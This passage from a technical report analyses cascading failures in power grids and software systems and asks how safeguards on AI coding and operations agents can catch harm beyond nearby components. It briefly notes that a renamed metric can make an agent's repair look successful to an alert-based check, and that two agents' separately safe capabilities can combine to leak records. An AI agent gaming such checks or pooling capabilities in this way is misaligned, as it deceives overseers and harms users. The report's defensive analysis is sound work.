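2. For each component i, calculate its own propagation rate, λᵢ. If two components fail together and three outages follow, each of the two counts as having caused 1.5.
3. For each pair, calculate g(j|i), the share of the outages following i that are outages of j.
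4. Combine the two numbers into the probability that j fails in the generation after i:

h(i,j) = 1 − e^(−λᵢ · g(j|i)).

For example, if an outage of i leads to 0.8 further outages on average, and a quarter of those are outages of j, the arrow from i to j has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

Hines and colleagues applied this to a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,896 lines and transformers. They simulated the loss of each of the 4,191,960 possible pairs, and only 3,170, about one in 1,300, caused any further outage. The arrows in the resulting influence graph formed a very different pattern from the grid's wiring. Cascades jump around the physical grid but move one arrow at a time in the influence graph, so Hines and colleagues call them local in that graph.

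This is partly true by definition, because the method attributes every outage to the generation just before it. There is better evidence from Hines and colleagues, who used the graph to generate artificial cascades. These closely matched the original simulations in their sizes and in how often each component failed, but included too few of the longest cascades. The graph also treats simultaneous outages as acting independently, although real ones can combine to overload the same line.

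A few lines caused most of the spread. λᵢ was zero for most components, and halving a component's chance of failing during a cascade had almost no effect for 83% of components. Hines and colleagues then doubled the ratings of the ten most critical lines in the graph and repeated the simulations. Cascades with at least 50 outages became 94% less likely, and the risk from large blackouts fell by about 80%.

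A conventional ranking, which orders lines by how much strain their loss puts on the rest of the grid, did much worse. On 614 of the most damaging pairs, upgrading its top ten lines reduced the average number of further outages from 55.8 to 42.5, while upgrading the influence graph's top ten reduced it to 14.1. One reason is that a line can start large cascades without ever passing one on. In a small test grid, losing one line led to 3.78 further outages on average, far more than any other, but that line never failed as a result of another outage, so making it less likely to fail during a cascade would achieve nothing.

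A safeguard could use an influence graph instead of a wiring map, but it might still need a large radius. After the first generation, each outage in the Polish model led to 0.92 more on average. At that rate, a check would have to follow the arrows for 47 generations to miss no more than 2% of the expected further outages. After the ten upgrades, the rate was 0.79, and 17 generations would be enough. The graph describes the grid at only one level of demand, so an operator would need new simulations for other conditions, such as a summer night.

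### The N-1 rule

Grid operators avoid choosing a radius by checking the whole network. Under the N-1 rule, a grid of N components has to keep working after the loss of any one of them. To test this, an operator removes one component from a model of the grid, recalculates the flows throughout the network and compares the flow on each line with the line's rating. The operator then restores that component and repeats the test for the next one. The grid passes if every calculation gives a stable state with all flows within their limits.

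Applying the rule to the ring reveals the problem immediately. Without the direct line, the far line would have to carry 1.0 units but is rated for only 0.8, so the operator must upgrade the far line or limit the power sent to 0.8 units. To take a line out of service, an agent would have to show that the grid without that line still passes the same test.

This whole-system check is feasible because it covers one loss at a time and examines only the state in which the grid settles. Checking the Polish model takes 2,896 calculations for single losses, about 4 million for pairs and about 4 billion for groups of three. Soltan and colleagues prove that finding the group of a given size whose loss does the most damage is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Planners can still test very large numbers of cases. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa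 podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports on a study in the journal *Joule* that examined billions of possible triggers for a European blackout. The study found that blackouts could become more likely as the grid approaches zero carbon emissions, unless investment in stability and transmission rises.

The N-1 rule makes cascades harder to start. Hines and colleagues used a version of the Polish grid that satisfied it, which helps explain why so few pairs caused further outages. But the rule offers much less protection once one component has failed. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an example. A broken wire first disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, a power source unexpectedly reduced its output, and the remaining lines became increasingly overloaded. One of them disconnected, which tripped the last two connections to one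 area. The isolated area had far more demand than supply and collapsed immediately.

### Lines that trip before the grid settles

An N-1 calculation of the final flows can also miss what happens on the way there. When a line fails, the flows on other lines swing past their new values before settling, much as a weight on a spring drops below its resting point. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, estimate the peak as

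F(max) ≈ F(old) + 2 · (F(new) − F(old)).

A line whose flow rises from 0.4 to 0.7 would briefly carry about 1.0, so if it is rated at 0.8, it could trip even though the final flow is safe. In the ring, where the flows rise from 0.1 to 1.0, the estimated peak is 1.9, so even the nearby lines, rated at 1.2, might trip. These estimates are slightly high because they ignore damping, which makes the swings die down.

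Schäfer and colleagues first show the effect in a grid with five nodes and seven lines. After one line fails, the final flows they calculate are within the limits of all the remaining lines. But when they simulate the motion over time, another line exceeds its limit after about a second, and the resulting cascade disconnects the whole grid.

They then simulated a network with the layout of the Spanish grid, which has 98 nodes and 175 lines. With one setting for the line limits, an initial failure affected six lines on average. A calculation using only the final flows predicted an average of just one additional failure. The outcome varied greatly depending on which line failed first. One initial failure led to a total of 14 failed lines within seven seconds, while another caused no further failures.

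These simulations used uniform line strengths and disconnected a line the moment it exceeded its limit. Overheating takes longer than a one-second swing, so the real risk depends on how quickly each line's protective device reacts. The calculation may also find a new balanced state that is unstable. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2019) show in *Small disturbances can trigger cascading failures in power grids* that a tiny disturbance can push the grid away from such a state and start a cascade.

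### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that no single fault was responsible and that excessive voltage had driven the collapse, which had never happened before in a European blackout.

In an alternating-current grid, some of the power, called reactive power, moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and when that equipment disconnects, the voltage rises. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that morning, and they had devices that disconnected them if the voltage got too high.

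ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives most of the following sequence. The last step comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A trip near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
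| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The Granada trip shows that a protective device can act on a local measurement with no information about how its action will affect the voltage elsewhere. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes how a device on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer detected too high a voltage and disconnected the transformer. The main grid, on the other side, was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420 that most of Europe treats as the upper limit. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

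Many of the devices also had the wrong settings. Some disconnected generators at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings would have left a margin of five kilovolts at most, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. In contract terms, the grid's guarantee barely met the generators' assumption.

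A check of Portugal's generators just before 12:33:18 would have found that none had disconnected, but six seconds later the country's whole power system had collapsed. This happened partly because all generators in a connected alternating-current grid have to turn in step. When Spain lost so much generation, the frequency dropped in both countries, and both fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

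The emergency systems worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which restores the balance between supply and demand but doesn't lower a high voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power but had to be switched on by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

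An earlier repair had made the grid more vulnerable. In the half hour before the blackout, the power flows began to swing back and forth. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected some lines in Spain, and the swings died down. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The repair would have passed a check that looked only at whether the swings had stopped.

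The panel couldn't explain every disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no recordings of the faults, and that many events happened too close together to establish their exact order. The general mechanism is well supported, but nobody can say how many generators would have stayed connected with correct settings.

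It can still make sense for protective devices to act on local measurements. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when their output dropped, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The panel recommends that generators adjust to the voltage they measure. This rule is also local, but it makes a generator absorb more reactive power when the voltage is high, which helps other generators stay connected.

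### Where software behaves like a grid

Software can have overloads like the one in the ring. A load balancer is a program that divides requests among several servers running the same service. If one of ten equally busy servers fails, the balancer sends a ninth of the failed server's traffic to each of the others, including any in another country. A distant server with little spare capacity may fail next, even though the servers never call one another and so have no link between them in the dependency graph.

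Many balancers also stop using a server that responds too slowly. Its traffic then goes to the other servers and slows them down, so the balancer may remove those as well. As in Spain, each removal can be justified by the measurement that triggered it and still cause the next one.

The swing after a failure also has a counterpart in the shop. Payment takes four minutes to restart. If 50 customers a second try to pay during that time, 12,000 are left waiting. If a tenth of them try again in the first second after payment returns, it receives 1,200 requests, although its contract covers only 100 a second. A check based on normal traffic would miss this overload.

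The most important limit of this comparison is that software has no equivalent of the electrical equations. A grid operator can calculate the effect of any outage because the same physical laws govern every line. When a software service fails, what happens to its requests depends on code and settings, which differ between systems and which an agent may have just changed. An N-1 test for software therefore usually means a simulation or a trial failure, and either can leave out something that matters, as GuardedAct's simplified copy of the services may.

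Software also has an advantage over a power grid, because a service can refuse requests, put them in a queue or, like checkout under its cap, limit how many it sends. When a power line fails, its power moves to the other lines at once and can't be delayed.

The N-1 rule poorly fits some agent actions. It covers the loss of one component, but copies of a service usually run the same code with the same settings, so one bad configuration change can disable them all at once. Many software failures also involve no overload. If an agent's edit makes the storefront show prices in the wrong currency, customers can pay the wrong amount even when every server has spare capacity.

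## What do coding and operations agents miss when they check only nearby components?

When a software fault involves no overload, the direct way to find out what an edit breaks is to make the edit and run everything that might depend on it. Su and colleagues did this in artificial systems of four to seven services, and in real open-source libraries together with other projects that use them. Every edit they studied passed the tests of the repository it changed, so a check limited to that repository would have approved it.

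### Edits that pass their own tests

Su and colleagues call the components that use an edited interface its consumers. They asked a coding agent to list the consumers that an edit would break, and then to update the ones at risk before the edit went live. The agent, a small open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, listed only 44% of the affected consumers in the artificial systems and 28% in the real libraries. After training on the recorded outcomes of other edits, it listed 59% and 50%. The number of services left broken per task also fell, from 0.60 to 0.36 in the artificial systems and from 0.39 to 0.31 in the real libraries. Larger models might do better before training, but the comparison didn't include any.

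In a separate experiment, they compared two ways of predicting which components an edit will break. One follows the dependency graph backwards from the edit and flags every component that relies on the edited interface, directly or through others. This already covers more than a local check would, because it has no radius. The other is a language model trained on the outcomes of executed edits. The score, called F1, rewards correct warnings and penalises both misses and false alarms:

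F1 = 2 × (components correctly flagged) / (components flagged + components broken).

For example, if four components break and a method flags three, two of them correctly, it scores 4/7, or about 0.57. On 90 edits to artificial systems that the trained model had not seen, following the graph scored 0.431 on average and the model scored 0.571.

Following the graph worked better than the trained language model for breaks that travel along recorded links, but the model found more of the others. A much simpler statistical formula, also fitted to executed edits, scored higher overall than the language model. The advantage over the graph therefore seems to come mainly from learning from real outcomes.

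Giving the model more of the map didn't always help either. It normally read up to 30 links, all within two steps of the edit. When Su and colleagues added information about how the services were deployed and which calls they made while running, the score fell to 0.469, probably because the additions crowded out more useful links. The score rose to 0.592 when the limit was raised to 60 links.

### Most modules reach little, and a few reach almost everything

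Following a dependency graph to its end can mean checking one module or nearly all of them. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) measured this in five open-source tools for building web services, treating each directory of code as a module. A module's reach is the share of all modules that depend on it, directly or indirectly, counting the module itself.

| Project | Modules | Median reach | 90th-percentile reach |
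|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 6.2% | 87.5% |
| Gin | 7 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Axum | 90 | 1.1% | 91.1% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In Axum, a reach of 1.1% is one module out of 90, so at least half of the modules have no recorded dependants. At the 90th percentile, an edit can affect 82 modules. A safeguard that always checked the same number of components would waste effort on most of Axum's modules and miss most of what depends on the rest.

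Even the 90th percentile can miss the most important modules. FastAPI's is only 1.0%, yet its core package reaches 177 of the 195 modules. Developers had also changed that package more than any other, with 38 commits in 90 days. An agent doing ordinary work on FastAPI would therefore edit the core far more often than if it picked modules at random.

Tiwari and colleagues built a tool, also called Assay, that decides which earlier test results are still valid after an edit. It stores each result with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tested module's contents and the fingerprints of the modules it depends on. Editing any of these modules changes the fingerprint and invalidates the old result. As with the spanning-tree labels, a change in a distant module can be detected at the tested module.

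They compared this with a simpler rule under which a result expires only if the module's own code changes. After random edits to four modules, the simpler rule missed 23% of the necessary re-tests in FastAPI and 68% in Axum. The fingerprints miss none of the re-tests that the recorded dependencies require, but the share of results that must be re-tested varies widely, from 8% in FastAPI to 66% in Axum and 82% in Gin.

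These figures overstate the likely damage along recorded links, since many dependants still work after an edit. They can also leave out damage along links that Assay fails to record. Assay finds imports in most languages by matching patterns in the text, so it can miss an import that a program chooses while running, or one in generated code. It then keeps treating an outdated test result as valid.

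### Dependencies that the map leaves out

In Su and colleagues' artificial systems, 34.8% of the breaks reached a component only through a hidden dependency. That figure depends partly on how many links they chose to delete to imitate the gaps in real dependency maps. They deleted 60% of the links that show one service reading another's database, 35% of those for direct calls and 30% of those for subscriptions to event messages.

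The real libraries provide stronger evidence because their gaps arose naturally and the breaks were real test failures. Of 450 randomly chosen edits, 337 passed the edited library's own tests, but 15.7% of those 337 broke something downstream that following the graph had missed. Su and colleagues generated these edits for the experiment, so the share could differ for developers' everyday changes.

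Hidden dependencies also tend to cluster. When Su and colleagues chose edits to parts of the code where the graph had been wrong before, the share rose from 15.7% to 24.4%. A safeguard could record these places and test edits to them more thoroughly. Prediction alone is much less effective. On the real libraries, the trained model's F1 for breaks that the graph missed was 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the graph method.

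Some hidden dependencies don't involve a program's source code at all. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, collects several examples:

- In March 2023, an automatic security update to the operating system on Datadog's machines deleted the network routes that its services used. Between 50% and 60% of the machines in its clusters went offline. No application's code mentioned the operating system.
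- In November 2022, RevenueCat moved to a new version of its database. The new database lacked the statistics it needed to plan queries efficiently, and most of the company's systems failed under normal traffic. The rehearsals had tested reading but not writing.
- Monitoring alerts refer to measurements by name. If an upgrade renames a measurement, the alert finds no data and never fires, and no error message appears.
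- Two services that never call each other can share a database table. If one deletes a row, the other may be left with records that refer to nothing.

The renamed measurement is especially dangerous for an operations agent. If the agent's safeguard judges repairs by whether alerts stop, an upgrade that silences an alert by renaming the measurement looks like a success.

Seedat proposes looking for components with similar descriptions as well as following recorded links. In a test system with 13 items, following links alone found 79% of the affected items, and 93% of the warnings were correct. Adding text similarity found all the affected items, but only 45% of the warnings were correct. Seedat wrote both the system and the answer key, so the test shows the trade-off but not how large it would be in practice.

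### Why a better predictor can't remove the error

Su and colleagues also prove that no predictor can reduce its error below a certain level if it receives only the recorded graph and the proposed action. This is because two systems can give the predictor the same input and still behave differently, much as in the argument about rings and chains.

Imagine 100 shops with identical dependency graphs. In each one, an agent renames a field in the replies that payment sends to orders. In 30 of the shops, orders reads that field and breaks. In the other 70, it ignores the field and keeps working. The predictor receives the same input every time, so it has to give the same answer every time. If it gives f as the probability of a break, its average squared error is

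0.3 × (1 − f)² + 0.7 × f².

The best possible answer is f = 0.3, which still gives an error of 0.21. In general, if a component breaks in a share p of the systems that look alike, its error is at least p(1 − p), and the total error is at least the sum of these amounts over all components.

A larger radius can't overcome this limit, because the proof already assumes the predictor sees the entire recorded graph. More training can bring a predictor closer to the limit, but getting below it requires information outside the graph, such as the code of the orders service or the result of running it. In one comparison on the real libraries, showing the trained model how each consumer used the edited code raised its F1 on hidden breaks from 0.142 to 0.198.

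The proof concerns squared error in probabilities, not F1, so it doesn't show how far F1 could rise above 0.571. It does mean that a safeguard working from a map should give probabilities instead of a yes or no.

### When another check is worth its cost

Probabilities are useful because they help a safeguard decide whether to run a further test. Suppose an edit will break a particular consumer with probability p. Leaving it broken costs b, updating it in advance costs u, and running a test that reveals whether it will break costs c. The safeguard can do nothing, at an expected cost of p·b, or update the consumer, at a cost of u. It can also run the test and update the consumer only if necessary, at an expected cost of c + p·u. The test is worth running if

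c + p·u < min(u, p·b).

Su and colleagues set b, the loss from a break, at 0.25 and u, the loss from updating the consumer, at 0.05. If the probability of a break, p, is 30% and running a test adds a loss of 0.02, the average loss is 0.075 for doing nothing, 0.05 for updating, and 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.035 for testing first, so testing is the best choice. With these values, testing is best whenever p is between 10% and 60%. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to update without testing. If the loss from a break were ten times as large, testing would be worthwhile from a probability of just under 1%.

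A dependency graph alone isn't enough to make this decision, because it only marks each consumer as reachable or not. This amounts to setting p to 1 or 0, and the rule never recommends a test at either value.

Su and colleagues then compared several strategies on 40 tasks in the artificial systems. Each task starts with a value of 1. Every break, update and test lowers that value, and releasing the edit lowers it by another 0.05.

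| Strategy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Update every consumer that the graph flags | 0.685 |
| Update consumers that the trained model considers likely to break | 0.757 |
| Test every consumer, at 0.02 each | 0.780 |
| Do a trial run of the whole system, at 0.05 | 0.823 |
| Test every consumer, at 0.01 each | 0.826 |

So at these test costs, running the components worked better than predicting what would happen to them. Applying the cost rule to the model's own probabilities helped only a little, with a return of at most 0.775 when tests cost 0.01, probably because the rule depends on those probabilities being accurate. Most of the breaks that the model missed were in components that the graph didn't flag. If the model gives such a component a probability near zero, the rule won't select it for testing.

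The advantage of testing every consumer depends on the systems being small. The amounts spent imply an average of 4.6 consumers per task. At that size, testing them all would stop beating prediction once each test cost more than about 0.025, a tenth of the cost of a broken service. With 50 consumers, even tests at 0.01 each would cost 0.5, as much as two broken services.

A trial run avoids this problem because one run covers every consumer, including those that the map leaves out. When the model's probabilities were used to choose which tasks warranted a trial run, the return stayed at 0.823 while resource use for trial runs fell from 0.05 to 0.01 per task. But trial runs need a safe environment, because a live system can't be reset afterwards.

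### Simulating a repair within three links

Operations agents face this problem with every repair, and GuardedAct addresses it by running a simplified copy of the services. Cai and colleagues tested it on a small social network made of 30 units of software. They introduced five faults, 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network connection. They measured collateral damage as the share of previously healthy services that a repair made worse.

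| Method | Collateral damage | Incidents that recovered | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model repairs directly | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Fixed repair for each fault | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| The model chooses from five types of repair | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35% |

Collateral damage fell by about 80% between the first row and the last. More than half of that reduction came from limiting the model to five types of repair, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change. The rest came from the combination of running the simulation and sending 35% of actions to a human. The experiment doesn't show how much damage would remain if no human were available.

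The three-link limit is based on a pilot study in which little harm spread farther, but the study measured particular systems at particular times. In an application with only 30 units, few services may be more than three links apart. According to the branching calculation, the share of harm beyond three links can also rise steeply at peak load.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one application, with five kinds of fault. GuardedAct also relies on a complete dependency graph. If a dependency were missing from the graph, the neighbourhood used for the risk score would leave out the affected service, and the simulated copy, which follows the same graph, would not pass the harm to it. If the diagnosis is wrong, a repair to the wrong service can look harmless in the simulation and run automatically while the original fault continues.

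### Failures that outlast their cause

The simulation also stops after 60 seconds, which matters for metastable failures, a type of failure that Bronson and colleagues (2021) named and analysed in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In these failures, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls this point uncontroversial.

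The most familiar loop is a retry storm, in which timeouts cause retries that cause more timeouts, as could happen between checkout and payment. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple arithmetic example in which a server handles three requests per round. Clients send one retry for each waiting request beyond the first four, up to three retries per round, and these join the queue one round later.

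Suppose nine requests arrive together and no more follow. The queue shrinks from 9 to 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 and then 0. If ten arrive, the queue goes from 10 to 7 and stays there forever, because in each round the server completes three requests and three retries take their place. One extra request therefore turns a short delay into a permanent failure. The model has no limit on how often clients retry, whereas real clients usually give up eventually.

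Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, show how to calculate a safe level of traffic. If C is a system's normal capacity and w is the most that feedback can multiply the load, the system recovers by itself from any temporary trigger as long as its normal load is below

C / w.

If feedback can also reduce capacity, the formula divides by that factor too. Suppose the payment service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. With one attempt per request, w is 1 and the safe level is 100. If an agent allows three attempts, w becomes 3 and the safe level falls to about 33. Once enough requests time out, retries can raise the load from 60 to 180 a second, which keeps the service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Operators may have to turn away nearly half of the normal traffic before the service recovers.

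Another loop involves a cache, a fast store of recent answers that reduces the load on a database. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If an agent then restarts the cache, it comes back empty and all 3,000 requests go to the database, which is too slow to answer before they time out. The cache stores only answers that arrive in time, so it stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded.

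Such failures are uncommon but severe. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21, though a few of the reports lacked enough detail to be certain. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade were of this kind. Problems such as faulty configuration changes, bad code releases and undetected bugs triggered about 45% of the incidents, and retries sustained more than half. Outages typically lasted 4 to 10 hours. Agents already edit code and change configurations, so they can trigger such failures in the same ways.

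### Why a 60-second simulation can miss one

A retry storm may involve only a client and a server. They are neighbours, so even a check of radius 1 includes both. The check misses the failure because it doesn't run for long enough, or under conditions that would reveal it.

The collapse can be slow. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter in which traffic peaked 48 minutes after the start. A growing queue of requests filled the memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, which made the queue grow further. Operators began reducing the load at 83 minutes. At around 110 minutes, the load was over 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was over 50% longer and requests were still failing. The service recovered only when operators restarted it. A simulation of the first minute after the peak would have missed most of this.

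The failure may also occur only after a trigger that the simulation doesn't include. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a database with three copies and cut the main copy's processing power by 80%. After a nine-second cut, the database recovered. After a ten-second cut, it completed about 90% fewer requests than before and still hadn't recovered when the experiment ended several minutes later. It did recover from ten-second cuts of 78%, and from one of 80% when normal traffic was 30% lower. An agent's new retry setting could pass simulations of a minute of normal traffic and of many minor faults, then fail weeks later during a slightly longer fault.

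A simulation can't detect a retry storm unless it reproduces how clients retry. Replaying recorded traffic, as GuardedAct does, isn't enough, because the recording contains the retries that clients made at the time, not the ones they would make if the repair slowed a service down.

Even if the overload appears in the simulation, 60 seconds may be too short to tell a slow recovery from no recovery. In their cache experiment, Huang and colleagues waited an hour before counting a failure as permanent. GuardedAct's evaluation has a similar problem. It counts a service as healthy after 30 seconds of normal performance, so it could count an incident as resolved even if the service failed again later.

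Metastable failures also weaken GuardedAct's assumption about which actions are easy to undo. GuardedAct rates rolling back a configuration change as far more reversible than a restart, but restoring the old setting doesn't necessarily end a retry storm that the new one started.

A short simulation is enough in some systems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a metastable failure requires a loop in which some quantity, such as the length of a queue, depends on its own earlier value. Without such a loop, the system's output depends only on what it received in the last k rounds, for some fixed number k. Any disturbance therefore disappears from the output after k rounds, and a simulation that runs longer than that captures its whole effect. A loop doesn't always cause such a failure, since an ordinary queue without retries has one and still empties. But retries, caches and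 queues are so common that few large services could rely on this proof.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical method. Its example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, traffic rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to normal. The server didn't recover in the remaining 30 minutes when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the limit was 35.

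The likely reason is that a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, while the client is still waiting. An agent that raised the limit from 35 to 150 to reduce rejected requests could therefore prevent the server from recovering after a surge. Testing the edited server under normal traffic would not reveal this problem.

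Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, think it is infeasible to find such settings by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and traffic. They first use a mathematical model, which runs in seconds, to find the dangerous combinations. They then confirm these with simulations that take minutes, with a stand-in service that takes hours to test, and finally with the real system. A safeguard could run the mathematical model whenever an agent changes a timeout, a queue limit or a number of retries. The results would still need confirmation, because after the surge the stand-in service had a 20% higher share of retries than the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues hadn't yet found out why.

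## How can actions that each pass a check do harm together?

The shop stores its orders in a database with three copies and needs at least two of them running. At noon all three are running. One agent wants to stop copy 1 to install an update, and another wants to stop copy 2 to replace a disk. Each agent confirms that the other two copies are running, and then both agents stop their copies. Only copy 3 is left running, so the shop can't take orders.

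Both agents had a complete map and accurate readings, and no failure spread from one component to another. The harm occurred because at least one agent's check, though correct when made, was out of date by the time that agent acted.

If xᵢ is 1 while copy i is running and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.

Each action reduces the number of running copies by 1. Starting from 3, either action alone leaves 2, which meets the requirement, but both together leave only 1, which doesn't. If the agents had acted one after the other, the later check would have counted only two running copies and blocked the second action.

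Database researchers call this fault write skew. Two processes read the same data, then each changes a different part of it, and together the changes break a rule that covers both parts. Many databases cancel one of two simultaneous changes to the same record, but that doesn't help here because the agents change different records.

A larger radius doesn't help either, since both agents already saw all three copies. The risk depends on how long an agent waits between reading the state and acting. Suppose each agent stops its copy about once an hour, at random times, and acts eight seconds after reading the state. That is roughly the delay GuardedAct's simulation adds. The two agents collide whenever they read the state within eight seconds of each other, which happens about 39 times a year. If each action instead waits ten minutes for a human's approval and nobody repeats the check afterwards,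 they collide about eight times a day. So a slower and more careful check can make this kind of harm more likely. Adding agents does too, because ten agents form 45 pairs that could collide.

In terms of Jones's contracts, each agent relies on the other copies staying up until it acts, but neither agent guarantees this to the other. Repeating the check just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action, but to close it, the system has to read the state and change it in one indivisible step, or let only one agent act at a time.

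### The AWS disruption of October 2025

Two automated processes interfered with each other in a similar way at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Other programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses.

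One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan that assigns servers to each of DynamoDB's names. Another program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect, one name at a time. AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate locations so that updates continue if one of them fails. Two of them, called A and B here, interfered as follows:

1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the one in force. The check passes, and A begins to apply the plan.
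2. A runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several names.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many newer plans. Enactor B takes one of these and quickly applies it to every name.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main regional name and replaces B's new plan with its own old one.
6. The clean-up deletes A's plan because of its age, and the regional name no longer leads to any server.

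A had checked its plan only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by step 5. B's clean-up correctly identified A's plan as old, but A had just put that plan into use. Either action alone would probably have done little damage. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have run on an outdated list of servers, and without A's late update, the clean-up would have deleted an unused plan.

AWS had guarded against simultaneous updates by making each Enactor change a name in a single transaction, so two Enactors could never leave a name with a mixture of two plans. But the age check happened before the transaction, so its result could be out of date by the time the transaction ran.

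The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the fault began. By then, a system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the records that let it control each server, because renewing them required DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and each timeout created more work. Like the metastable failures described earlier, this overload continued after its trigger was gone. It ended only after engineers limited incoming work and restarted the managing machines.

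Later that morning, a health-checking system tested new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived. It took healthy machines out of service, which left some applications with too few to carry their traffic. Each removal followed a failed test, but the tests didn't measure how much capacity the other removals had already taken away. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

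The Planner and the Enactors are conventional programs, not AI agents. An agent could easily leave a longer gap between reading a status and acting on it, because it may spend minutes reasoning in between.

### Capabilities that combine

Actions can also do harm together when everyone's information is up to date. Spera's two agents, for example, are safe separately but not together. If one agent can read customer records and the other can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records. Similarly, several small disclosures can add up to more than a user agreed to share.

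Spera models this situation with a capability hypergraph. Its points are capabilities, and each link is a rule that certain capabilities together produce another. Unlike a link in a dependency graph, a link in this hypergraph can start from several points, and it takes effect only if all of them are present.

The smallest example has three points: u₁ (read the records), u₂ (send email outside) and f (leak the records), which is forbidden. Its only rule is

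{u₁, u₂} → f.

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything A can lead to. The construction starts with C₀ = A. Each step forms Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ everything the rules produce from capabilities already in Cᵢ. When a step adds nothing new, the result is cl(A). A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

| Starting set | Added in step 1 | Added in step 2 | Closure | Safe? |
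|---|---|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | nothing | – | {u₁} | yes |
| {u₂} | nothing | – | {u₂} | yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | f | nothing | {u₁, u₂, f} | no |

These three rows are the whole proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The joint precondition is essential. If every rule had only one precondition, then

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

so the combined agents could reach only what one of them could already reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

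The database example fits the same model. If sᵢ means "copy i is down" and f means "too few copies are running", the rules are {s₁, s₂} → f, {s₁, s₃} → f and {s₂, s₃} → f. But capabilities in the model never expire. Once an agent had stopped copy 1, it could never stop copy 2 under the model, even after copy 1 was running again. The model therefore suits permissions and knowledge, which tend to accumulate, better than temporary states.

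### What the exact check costs

Computing a closure is fast. With n capabilities and m rules that have at most k preconditions each, it takes on the order of n + mk steps. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to three preconditions each, that is about 16,000 steps. A safeguard could therefore repeat the check whenever an agent joins a team or gains a tool.

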